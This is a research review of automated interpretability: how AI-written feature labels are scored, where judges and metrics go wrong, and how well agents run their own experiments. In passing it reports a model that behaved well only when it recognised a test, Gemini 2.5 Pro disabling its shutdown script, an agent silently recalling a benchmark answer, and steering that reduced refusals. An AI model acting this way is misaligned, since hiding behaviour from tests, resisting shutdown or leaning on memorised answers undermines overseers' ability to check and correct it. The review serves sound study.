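AI systems were already writing labels for Anthropic's features in 2025. Researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Work on circuits was much further behind. Researchers had found a small number by hand, while Amodei expected a single model to contain millions. Anthropic was working on ways to automate the search.

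By 2026, Anthropic was also delegating whole cycles of alignment research to Claude in its AAR experiments, from the literature search to the final test. Most of this work isn't interpretability, but Claude did use steering, one of the field's tools, to make a model less prone to flattery. It steered the model away from flattering answers and used the resulting answers as training examples. Anthropic says that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers, it might want Claude to align its own stronger successors. This is close to what Superalignment set out to do, though Anthropic has not set a four-year deadline. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who worked on the AAR experiments, was among those who left OpenAI in 2024.

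### Google DeepMind's change of direction

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it would choose problems that matter for the safe development of very capable AI, and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which can be tested on today's models and stand in for goals that can't. One example is to train a hidden goal into a model and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can find it.

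The team gave two main reasons for the change. Models had become capable enough to show behavior worth studying, such as deception or resistance to being shut down. The team was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's. It had spent much of 2024 trying to improve the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then found it couldn't say what a better score was useful for. It made SAE research a lower priority after results on practical tasks were weaker than it had hoped. Robert Wiblin interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, in July 2025 and reported that Nanda already considered the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

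An example from Anthropic seems to have impressed the team. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When researchers compared the model's activity on two contrasting prompts and steered it away from the difference, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. This useful work on a new commercial model needed no dictionary of features and no labels. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless here.

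Sometimes the team didn't look inside the model either. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was going to shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They tested the guess by making the prompt clearer, and Gemini then complied every time.

In the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that researchers who ask for a payoff within ten years will miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how theirs would be used. Another, who had doubted the field for years, thought the outcome was foreseeable but thanked Nanda for announcing it, because "most people pivot quietly".

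Of the plans in the table, this is the closest to one that failed on its merits. The team had the staff and time to pursue it, and dropped it mainly because the results were disappointing. The team doesn't rule out that reverse-engineering could work with more time and investment, and it still considers SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. It also still sees a role for automation. It lists among the field's achievements that researchers have made investigations systematic enough for agents to do them, and it names teaching agents to do interpretability as a promising area.

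The new approach would change the work that agents get. A labeling pipeline makes most sense for someone who wants a complete catalog of a model's features. Under the new approach, a researcher is more likely to ask an agent why a model did one particular strange thing, as in the shutdown case. Such investigations are harder to standardize, but they can produce a prediction that anyone can test, such as that a small change to the prompt will stop the behavior. Testing a prediction is a better check than asking a judge to rate a label, as long as the task is a good proxy for what researchers want to measure. The team warns that a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss any serious deception.

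### Goodfire sells its agent

Goodfire built a research agent for its own staff and now sells a version of it, called Silico. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the company decided to sell it after seeing its own research speed up. An individual subscription costs $1,000 a month and covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 each. Goodfire hoped to double the number of experiments within a couple of months, and Balsam said it wasn't making significant money on these subscriptions.

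Silico runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Balsam, Goodfire adds the infrastructure to work on very large models, the ability to keep a long project on track, an interface for tracing a conclusion back to its evidence, and its researchers' judgment, written into the agent's instructions. Users are supposed to feel like a professor with a hundred graduate students. They still direct the work, and Balsam advises researchers to get good at debugging and at knowing when to push back on an agent.

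Balsam listed some impressive results. He said that in a one-day internal hackathon, staff used Silico to build leading classifiers for biological risk in protein models, and to remove half the parameters of some models with no loss of performance. An outside user, he said, rescued a failed training run by editing the model's weights. But the vendor chose these examples for a product launch, and a buyer would also want to know how many experiments produced nothing useful and how many apparent successes were wrong. The price per experiment also leaves out the customer's time. Goodfire had earlier named human checking as the main limit on how many of its agents' experiments it could use, and a subscriber running ten experiments a week will have to do that checking without Goodfire's staff.

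## Is a label easier to check than to write?

Labels ought to be the easiest product of automated interpretability to check. A label is one short claim about when a neuron or feature is active, and anyone who has the subject model can test it by running more text through the model. Any difficulty in checking labels will probably be worse for an agent's account of a whole circuit.

### How OpenAI scored its labels

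In OpenAI's 2023 procedure, GPT-4 wrote a label for a neuron and then, given only the label, predicted the neuron's activations on other excerpts, a step known as simulation. The score was the correlation between the predictions *p* and the real activations *a*:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²]

The sums run over all the tokens, and *ā* and *p̄* are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means the two are unrelated. Halving every prediction would not change the score, because it depends only on the pattern.

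According to Bills and colleagues, a member of the team, Leo Gao, discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that GPT-4's labels were too broad. Suppose a neuron like that one is active at "stop" only after "don't", and GPT-4 labels it "the word 'stop'". With invented activations, and each word counted as one token, a five-token text might look like this:

| | Don't | stop | before | this | stop |
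|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The averages are 2 and 4. The top of the formula comes to 8 + 48 + 8 + 8 − 12 = 60, and the two sums of squares are 80 and 120, so

*r* = 60 / √(80 × 120) ≈ 0.61.

On "Don't stop the music now", the same label would get a perfect 1, because it and the right label predict the same activations on that text. The score therefore depends heavily on which excerpts the program uses. OpenAI's mix of strongest and random excerpts saves money, since a small random sample may not activate the neuron at all. But the mix seldom shows that a label is too broad, as in the earlier example of a neuron that activates only on "2000".

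Even on this mix, most labels scored poorly. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, and Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700, still only 0.6 percent of the total. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) re-examined 400 of the neurons and found an average score of 0.16. Atkinson and Feucht note that scores also fell in deeper layers. Paid contractors wrote the labels that beat GPT-4's.

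These results come from an old explainer model labeling neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that SAE features scored significantly higher than neurons. Labels written by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a person's.

### Later tests and the errors they miss

A label can be too broad or too narrow, and researchers measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of texts that fit the label which also activate the feature. Recall is the share of activating texts that fit the label.

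*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5, while "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. Only "pet" has perfect precision and recall, so measuring just one of them isn't enough to distinguish the right label from a wrong one.

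One study tested the scoring measures themselves. It started from a correct label, removed half of the cases the label covered or added cases that didn't belong, and checked whether the score dropped as it should. Five of the 18 measures passed, including correlation. But correlation failed when the study calculated it as OpenAI's score does, on a mix of random excerpts and those that activated the neuron most strongly. The weakness in OpenAI's score therefore came from the sampling rather than the formula.

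Simulation also takes a lot of compute, which is partly why Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that take less. In one, detection, the judge reads the label and picks out the excerpts that should activate the feature, but doesn't have to find the right words within them. If the Portuguese feature were active only on Portuguese verbs, the label "Portuguese text" would still score well, since nearly every Portuguese excerpt has a verb in it.

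In fuzzing, a program marks some tokens in each excerpt and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. This would probably expose the verb mistake. But a label that names the right words and ignores their context can still do well, because the judge can accept every marked "stop" and reject the other marked words without knowing about "don't". Such a label should do worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests.

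Another approach is to have a model write new text from the label and see whether the feature activates. This is good at catching labels that are too broad, but it misses ones that are too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source labeling tools, describes a feature that activates on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't". If the label were just "stop", the model would soon write a sentence about a bus stop, and the feature wouldn't activate. But every sentence written for the label "'stop' after 'don't'" would activate it, so the test wouldn't show that the label leaves out "won't".

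All of these tests concern what activates a feature. Paulo and colleagues also tried scoring a feature's effects, by steering the subject model and measuring how much more likely a judge finds the label after reading the steered text. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. Many features with poor fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe, so a low score can mean that the label should have described the feature's effects instead of what activates it.

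| Test | What happens | Error it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on strongest and random excerpts | Judge predicts the activation at each token | Label too broad |
| Detection | Judge picks out activating excerpts | Wrong words in the right excerpts |
| Fuzzing | Judge decides whether marked tokens fit | Right words, wrong context |
| Generation | Model writes text to fit the label | Label too narrow |
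| Intervention scoring | Judge compares the label with steered text | Wrong account of what activates the feature |

### The problem of rare features

Most detection and fuzzing tests use a far higher share of activating text than a model normally processes. Paulo and colleagues, for example, compared ways of writing labels by testing the labels on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples per feature. A label can score very well on such a test even if nearly all the activations it predicts in ordinary text are wrong.

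As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose a feature is active at one token in 1,000. A judge using the label correctly predicts activation at 95 percent of the active tokens, and wrongly predicts it at 5 percent of the others. On a balanced test the label is 95 percent accurate. A million tokens of ordinary text contain 1,000 active tokens, of which the judge finds 950. They also contain 999,000 inactive ones, and the judge wrongly picks 49,950 of those. The share of its predictions that are real is

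950 / (950 + 49,950) ≈ 1.9 percent.

The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to a little under 0.1 percent for even half of the predicted activations to be real. Many features are rarer than in this example. Paulo and colleagues put activating examples at less than 0.01 percent of the relevant contexts for an SAE feature. At 0.01 percent, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, only about one predicted activation in 500 would be real.

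A test with 100 non-activating examples can't measure false alarms this finely. A label with a 1 percent false alarm rate would get all 100 right more than a third of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If the feature were active at one token in 1,000, more than 90 percent of that label's predictions of activity would still be false.

The label "Portuguese text" would do much better than the one in the illustration, because random English text gives a judge little reason to predict Portuguese. Vague labels are more likely to have the problem in the illustration. Huang and colleagues point out that more than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contain the words "related to", and it's hard to say what "mentions of pizza and related food items" rules out.

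Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one. This hides the problem because that probability doesn't depend on how rare the feature is. AUC was among the measures that failed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues, while a related measure that uses precision and recall passed.

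How much this matters depends on what the label is used for. A researcher who sees a feature activate and looks up its label mostly needs good recall. Someone who uses a "harmful requests" feature as an alarm needs precision too, because each false prediction is a text that seems to fit the label but doesn't set off the alarm.

### Measured error rates

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of OpenAI's best neuron labels, all scoring at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote sentences containing them. The researchers then measured whether the neuron activated on those sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for strings that did activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those strings fitted the label.

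Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. So on average, a neuron did not activate on about a third of what its label covered, and half of what did activate it fell outside the label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, labeled as responding to reflexive pronouns, activated on "themselves" and in a sentence about a doorknob, but not on "herself". Recall may be understated because any activation above zero counted. Within this top group, labels with higher OpenAI scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

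The causal tests, which used activation patching, went worse. Huang and colleagues chose tasks that depend on a concept, such as putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital. On most of them, patching neurons whose labels mentioned the concept changed the answer about as often as patching random neurons. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than chance, but neurons chosen by directly measuring which ones responded to the concept did far better. The network did contain groups of neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were little help in finding them.

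No audit of SAE labels quite matches this one, but Tian, Tian and Hu tested something close to precision, without using labels, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They showed a language model 15 excerpts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6 percent) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2 percent) on a fifth or fewer. A label such as "harmful requests" might describe every excerpt anyone has looked at, even though the feature doesn't activate on most other harmful requests.

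To check whether the new texts were poor imitations of the originals, people judged some of them without knowing where they came from. They rated 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of those that did activate it. Poor imitation therefore doesn't seem to explain the failures. However, the rates of 6 and 2 percent leave out many features, because Tian and colleagues excluded any that activated too rarely or didn't respond to shortened excerpts. In the largest dictionaries, this removed 79 percent of features. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, which most need automatic labels.

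### High scores for other reasons

A judge's score should depend on the label. Chen examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 small features from Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features. In 91 percent of the activating excerpts, the pipeline had put the token that activated the feature most strongly exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and says "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9 percent of the time, averaged over activating and non-activating examples, while the AI judges scored 83.8 percent. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, but a rule that only counts the marks, which depends less on the reconstruction, scored 96.9 percent.

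OpenAI's data has a shortcut too, because its files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227, well above the 0.16 that GPT-4 got by reading the labels. GPT-4 didn't see the excerpts in this order, so it couldn't have used this shortcut. Its scores still look weak, because a rule that uses no information about what the neuron responds to beats them.

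Chen didn't find that judges were using the shortcuts, though only a few of the stored examples could have revealed it. On new excerpts without the cue about position, one commercial judge scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among features, so that judge was clearly using the labels. But because the shortcuts exist, a score such as 0.84 can't be treated as good in itself. It needs to be compared with the score of the best rule that ignores the label, and with the same judge's score when given the wrong labels.

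Networks that have learned nothing can also get high scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The fuzzing scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. Scores did fall almost to chance when the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words, so the test doesn't pass everything.

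The labels for the random networks may well have been right. Features there tended to activate on one or a few particular tokens, and "the word 'Tuesday'" can be an accurate label for such a feature, because even a network with random weights responds differently to "Tuesday" than to other words. A high score therefore can't establish that the feature reflects something the model learned.

Scores also depend partly on luck. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models several times, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. Average scores barely changed, but the scores of individual features did. After a new random draw of excerpts from the same collection, on three of the four scoring methods, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Even for detection,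 the most stable method overall, lasting differences between features explained only 18 percent of the variation in scores across draws in one model and 7 percent in the other.

Some of that instability may arise because many features are about equally easy to label. Either way, a pipeline that accepts every label above some cutoff will accept a rather different set each time it runs. Averages over hundreds of features are much safer to use than any single feature's score.

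Fuzzing did worst. Its scores changed a good deal when van der Ben and colleagues changed only the wording of the labels. Yet when Paulo and colleagues compared scores with human ratings of 81 labels, fuzzing scores matched the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### Judges compared with people

*C2R* by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), a paper about a new way of training SAEs, includes a more recent comparison. Three people each acted as both explainer and judge for 30 features. For each feature, they read activating excerpts, wrote a label, and predicted which of 15 new excerpts would activate it, for a total of 450 predictions per person. GPT-5-mini was the AI judge. Its predictions matched theirs 97.3 percent of the time on average, but the correlation between the scores was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three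 people.

The two figures are compatible because most of the predictions were easy. In a sample test that Jin and colleagues print, the label is about round shapes, and nine of the 15 excerpts contain no word for anything round. Any two sensible readers would agree on those nine. The score depends on doubtful cases, such as "the eleventh round" of a competition. With average scores around 0.92, about one of a typical feature's 15 predictions is wrong. Disagreement on 2.7 percent of 450 predictions is about 12 excerpts, which is enough to change the ranking when spread over 30 features.

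So a judge like this can stand in for people when estimating how good a set of labels is on average. It is less reliable at identifying the bad labels, which a reviewer needs to do when deciding what to recheck. The study is small, and its annotators had high-school-level English and no stated expertise in interpretability. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini mostly agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.94, but two models from one developer may share mistakes. Agreement with ordinary readers may not be the right target either, because Parkhamchuk and Payne's judge did much worse with an expert's careful label than with a cruder one.

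### Which errors are cheap to find

Checking a label already costs more in computing than writing one. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labeling a million features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200. At their prices, scoring those labels by detection, with 100 examples each, would cost about $5,900. That is only about 0.6 cents per label, and no person has to read anything.

For that money, a pipeline can find labels that have little to do with their features. Adding fuzzing costs about the same again and catches many labels that identify the wrong words. Testing whether a feature responds to new examples of its concept is also cheap, since Tian and colleagues needed only ten generated texts per feature.

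Labels that are too broad are only slightly harder to catch, if the tester thinks of the right near miss. For the Portuguese feature this is Spanish or Galician, and a capable model will probably suggest both. For an obscure feature, nobody may know what the near misses are. Labels that are too narrow are harder to catch, because the tester has to find cases the label doesn't mention. It helps to sample weak activations as well as strong ones, and Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples alone covered the weaker ones poorly. But the wider sampling sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much, and it may still miss a rare second meaning.

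Small false alarm rates are expensive to verify. To be 95 percent confident that a label's rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester needs about 3,000 non-activating examples without a single false alarm. At the prices above, this costs roughly 18 cents a label, or $176,000 for a million features. The result would still be hard to interpret, because a judge that disagrees with people on 2.7 percent of predictions will make its own mistakes far more often than once in 1,000, and the tester couldn't tell those from faults in the label.

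Testing whether a feature does what its label implies takes the most work. Huang and colleagues had to devise tasks that depended on each concept and that the subject model could already do perfectly, and their chosen concepts covered only 27 percent of OpenAI's labels. Steering can be automated, but someone still has to decide which change in the output would count against the label.

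## How accurate are agents that run their own experiments?

An agent that designs its own experiments can look for near misses that a labeling pipeline would never test. If a label is "Portuguese text", for example, the agent can write a Galician sentence and check whether the network responds to it in the same way. It's hard to tell whether agents do this well enough to reach the correct explanation, because nobody knows the correct explanation for most parts of a real network.

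Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues at MIT (2023) got around this in *FIND* by having a program generate more than 2,000 functions for agents to study. The agents could run the functions on any input but couldn't see the code. One function returns a country's capital, except for South American countries, where it returns "undefined". An agent that tries only Japan, Mexico and France will miss the exception. The best agent failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately, and agents tended to get the general pattern right but the local details wrong. Rott Shaham thought they probably sampled too little in the irregular regions, according to *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024). Giving the agents relevant inputs to start with made them significantly more accurate.

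MAIA, the agent for image models, came from the same group a year later. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) reports that its descriptions of neurons were comparable to those written by human experts. The test included synthetic neurons with known answers. Both results come from language models that are now very old.

### Do the extra experiments help?

Haklay and colleagues built their circuit agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They tested it on six circuits that human researchers had already explained in published work, ranging from 8 to 64 attention heads. For each circuit, the agent received 20 example prompts and four tools. The first shows which earlier tokens an attention head draws on. The second, the logit lens, translates a component's output into the words it makes more likely. The third is activation patching, and the fourth assigns a number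 to each token in a prompt so that the agent can select the right one for an experiment.

Three measures compare the agent's answers with the published ones:

- For each component, a judge (GPT-5) reads the agent's description and picks the published description that fits it best. The score is the share of components matched correctly.
- Claude then sorts the components into groups with a shared function, and the judge matches each group's description in the same way. If a group has three heads and the judge's choice is right for two of them, the group scores two thirds.
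- The last measure needs no judge. A program pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in whatever way gives the best match, and counts the components in the right group.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls over three runs of each task. It scored fairly high but didn't consistently match the human analyses. A single-pass system did about as well. It gave the same Claude model a fixed set of results from the same tools, with randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and asked for a description straight away.

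On this test, letting the agent choose its experiments brought no consistent gain. Haklay and colleagues attribute this partly to the test itself. One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and head 9 in layer 9 copies the name "Mary" to the end. The agent swapped the names, changed the verb, added a third person, and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head works only for human names, which the single-pass system had no way of finding out. But the judge only had to match the description to one of six published ones, so the extra finding didn't affect the agent's score and wouldn't have even if it were false. The matching is also rather coarse. A circuit that compares years has only two published descriptions, so a judge choosing at random would get half of its components right.

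Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report a gain that looks clearer. Their agent starts from an ordinary one-shot label for a feature, revises it up to four times in response to experiments, and ranks all the labels on its seven measures. A revised label ranked first for 63.5 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.3 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

However, each feature had four revised labels and one original, so if all five were equally good, a revised label would win 80 percent of the time. Gemini's result is about what would be expected by chance. With Claude, the original won for 10 of the 60 features, compared with 12 expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original won nearly twice as often as expected by chance. The agent also chose its revisions using the same measures that later picked the winner, which should have favored the revised labels.

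Some of the revisions were improvements. One feature's original label was about "knowledge and understanding", particularly of technology, and the agent noticed that the feature responds to informal French. But the same example shows that the measures are unstable. Two of the revised labels said almost the same thing, that the feature detects colloquial French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. Yet the texts that should have activated the feature scored 2.24 standard deviations above the controls for one label and 0.72 below them for the other. The agent writes new test texts for each label, so much of the ranking presumably depends on which texts it happened to write.

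### Remembering the answer

Claude Opus 4.1 knew the circuit for the Mary and John sentences in detail from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about it without giving it any tools, Claude listed all 16 heads in five of the six published groups, by layer and number, but wrongly added two more to one of the groups. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit.

This would have been easy to miss. While working on the circuit, Claude never said it recognized the task and mostly used its own wording. It also made mistakes about the circuit, even though it could recite it almost perfectly.

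Informed guessing, like memory, can lead an agent to the published answer. One of the six circuits tracks which object is in which box. Claude said it didn't know this circuit, but from one example sentence it outlined a mechanism much like the published one. Four of the six published circuits contain "mover" heads that copy the answer to the end of the text, so an agent that guesses "copies the answer forward" for a head in a late layer will often be right without running experiments.

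To find out how much Claude relied on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results before showing them to it:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The results are genuine at α = 0 and pure noise at α = 1. Accuracy on the Mary and John circuit barely changed up to about α = 0.7, then fell sharply for both the agent and the single-pass system. If Claude had only been reciting the published answer, the noise wouldn't have lowered its accuracy, so it must have relied at least partly on the evidence.

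The flat part is harder to interpret. Suppose head 9 puts 0.87 of its attention on the name "Ryan", and α is 0.6. About 0.35 stays on "Ryan", and 0.52 moves to a random word. The head's role would be very hard to see in a single prompt. If the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, though, the 0.52 lands on a different word each time, while the name of the person receiving the gift keeps getting attention. A careful reader could still work out what the head does from this, but a careless one who half remembered the paper could also get it right, so the noise test can't distinguish between them.

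One way to avoid the problem is to keep the language model out of the search. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried this on a small network trained on Python code. Human researchers had already spent about a day finding four neurons in the network that deal with quotation marks. The system's search stage uses standard statistical tests to find neurons that are more active on one category of prompt than on others, so its results can't come from memory of a published answer. It found two of the four neurons in under two minutes. It missed one because that neuron responds to both single and double quotes, and the search tested for differences between them. It missed the other because that neuron acts on a quantity the system didn't measure. This is good evidence that the search finds the kinds of neurons it tests for, but someone still has to choose the right categories.

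The language model then wrote and tested explanations for 14 of the neurons the search had found, including ones for import statements and comments. Its predictions about new text were right 75 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### When the human answer is in doubt

Some of the agent's apparent mistakes may have been errors in the published papers. In the small model Pythia-160M, human researchers had labeled one head a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of them.

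That doesn't quite refute the label, since the researchers had described the head's role in one specific task. The previous token also came first 42 percent of the time, which is far more than chance when there are many earlier tokens to choose from. But anyone who took "previous-token head" as a general description would be wrong more than half the time.

The box-tracking circuit has a bigger problem. According to the published analysis, 40 of its heads fetch the correct object. But when Haklay and colleagues tested them on 500 examples, 28 attended most strongly to the correct object less than half the time, and one did so in only 2 percent of cases. An agent that described that head accurately would lose marks for contradicting the published analysis.

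Haklay and colleagues therefore used their swap test, which needs no human answers, to score the agent's groups. The change in the model's predictions when two heads trade weights serves as the distance between them, and a good grouping puts nearby heads together. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

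*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

averaged over all the heads. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, around 0 when they blur into each other, and negative when many heads are in the wrong group.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
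| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colors of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both AI systems beat random grouping everywhere, but their average scores are near or below zero. The human groups usually score higher, though not for the colors circuit. Groupings with higher swap scores also tended to agree more with the published groups, clearly for the first circuit in the table (rank correlation 0.74) but hardly at all for the second (0.03). The agent's groupings vary a lot between runs, so a researcher could use the swap score to choose the best of several, but it's too weak a check to decide whether to believe the one chosen.

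### Finding the right feature

Tan and colleagues ran a larger test with newer models in September 2026. The search for the Portuguese feature was one of 20 tasks in their SAEScientist-Bench. Other tasks covered concepts such as cats and tax filing, and each gave the agent 131,072 features to choose from. Ten agent configurations, each a model with the software it runs in, attempted every task three times, making 600 investigations. Experts had picked a reference feature for each task.

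The overall score is the average of the rank, selectivity and steering scores. The rank score compares how highly the agent's feature and the reference feature rank by activation on texts about the concept. If their average ranks in the dictionary are *r* and *R*, respectively, the score is 100 × 2*R*/(*r* + *R*). The selectivity score is 100 × (2*A* − 1), where *A* is the AUC for using the feature's activation to tell texts about the concept from control texts. For the steering score, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in the steered model's answers. The program subtracts the higher of the ratings for unsteered answers and for answers steered in a random direction, then rescales the difference so that the maximum is 100.

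| Score | Expert reference | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |
| Rank | 100.00 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Selectivity | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |

The agents were good at finding features that respond to the right texts. Their selectivity of 92.91 means that, about 96 percent of the time, a feature responds more strongly to a text about the concept than to a control text. The figure is more than 99 percent for the reference features, but they had an advantage because the reference's makers chose them using the evaluation texts.

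The rank score is also a little unfair to the agents, because it can mark down a feature that would be just as good as the reference for many purposes. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference (88.75 against 85). Sol still scored only 64 overall, against 95 for the reference, because its feature ranked about 643rd on Portuguese text while the reference ranked 13th.

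Other failures were clearly the agents' fault. Claude Opus 5 ran a sensible experiment, writing the same passage about a trip to a bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then submitted a feature that scored higher on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, tested its candidate on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms. The feature's activation was 70.25, which the agent dismissed as negligible in its report. When the evaluator steered with that feature and asked the model to introduce itself, the model said it was a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

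These agents could design controls and sometimes used them very well. In the cat task, Opus 5 found a feature that was strongly active on a sentence about a cat (32.92), then tested it on "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54). It recognized that the feature detected the letters "cat" and chose the expert feature instead. But a reviewer can't assume that an agent that ran the right experiment also drew the right conclusion.

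The agents weren't very consistent either. All three attempts at a task ended with the same feature in only 20 to 55 percent of tasks, depending on the model.

### What activates a feature and what it does

The agents differed most from the experts in steering. In the real estate task, the reference feature separated property listings from other texts perfectly but scored only 39 on steering. Another feature separated the texts less well, with an AUC of 0.917, but scored 90 on steering. Three of the agents chose it in seven of their nine attempts. A researcher would have learned little from the features' activations about which one makes the model write property listings.

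Strong steering can break answers, for instance by making them repetitive or incoherent. This happened to about a third of the steered answers with the feature that scored 90, and to more than half with another candidate that scored 94. The steering score doesn't penalize broken answers.

The agents couldn't steer before submitting, so they had to choose without the most relevant evidence. That evidence would probably have helped, since picking the best of Grok 4.6's three attempts at each task afterwards would have raised its steering score from 31.47 to 46.

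This is only part of the explanation, because most of the reference features also seem to have been chosen from activations, and those steered almost twice as well. Opus 5 tested the reference feature and then submitted a different one in 27 of its 60 investigations. On the 13 tasks where every agent passed over the reference at least once, the features they chose instead averaged only about 10 to 20 on steering, depending on the agent.

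Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system can steer models, and they give a well-controlled example. They asked it for a feature related to explosives, then steered Gemma 2 2B away from that feature's direction. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request. It still answered harmless prompts normally and still refused an unrelated illicit request, so the steering hadn't simply damaged the model or switched off all its refusals. But this example covers only one feature, and the system doesn't use steering results to rank its labels by default.

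Haklay and colleagues required their agent to run patching experiments, which test causes, but the judge only compared its descriptions with published ones. Tan and colleagues scored causal effects, but their agents had no tools for testing them. None of these studies both gave agents the means to test what a component does and systematically scored their claims about it. They show that agents can often find out what a feature responds to, but they are much weaker evidence that agents can find out what effect it has, which matters more for predicting or changing a model's behavior. Tests in which agents look for a behavior that researchers have planted come closer to measuring that ability.

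None of the studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026. Those models may misread fewer measurements and benefit more from choosing their own experiments than Claude Opus 4.1 did. Tan and colleagues' results give mixed evidence on how much a newer model helps. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.16 on steering and the older GPT-5.5 scored 23.19, but the two ran in different software. Claude Opus 5 scored 28.99 and the older Opus 4.8 scored 26.55, a difference well within the variation between runs. Repeating the tests with newer models would make the memory problem worse. Tan and colleagues' paper lists all 20 reference features by number, so a model trained on it could answer "41424" for Portuguese without running an experiment.

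## Overclaiming and the standards for accepting an AI's finding

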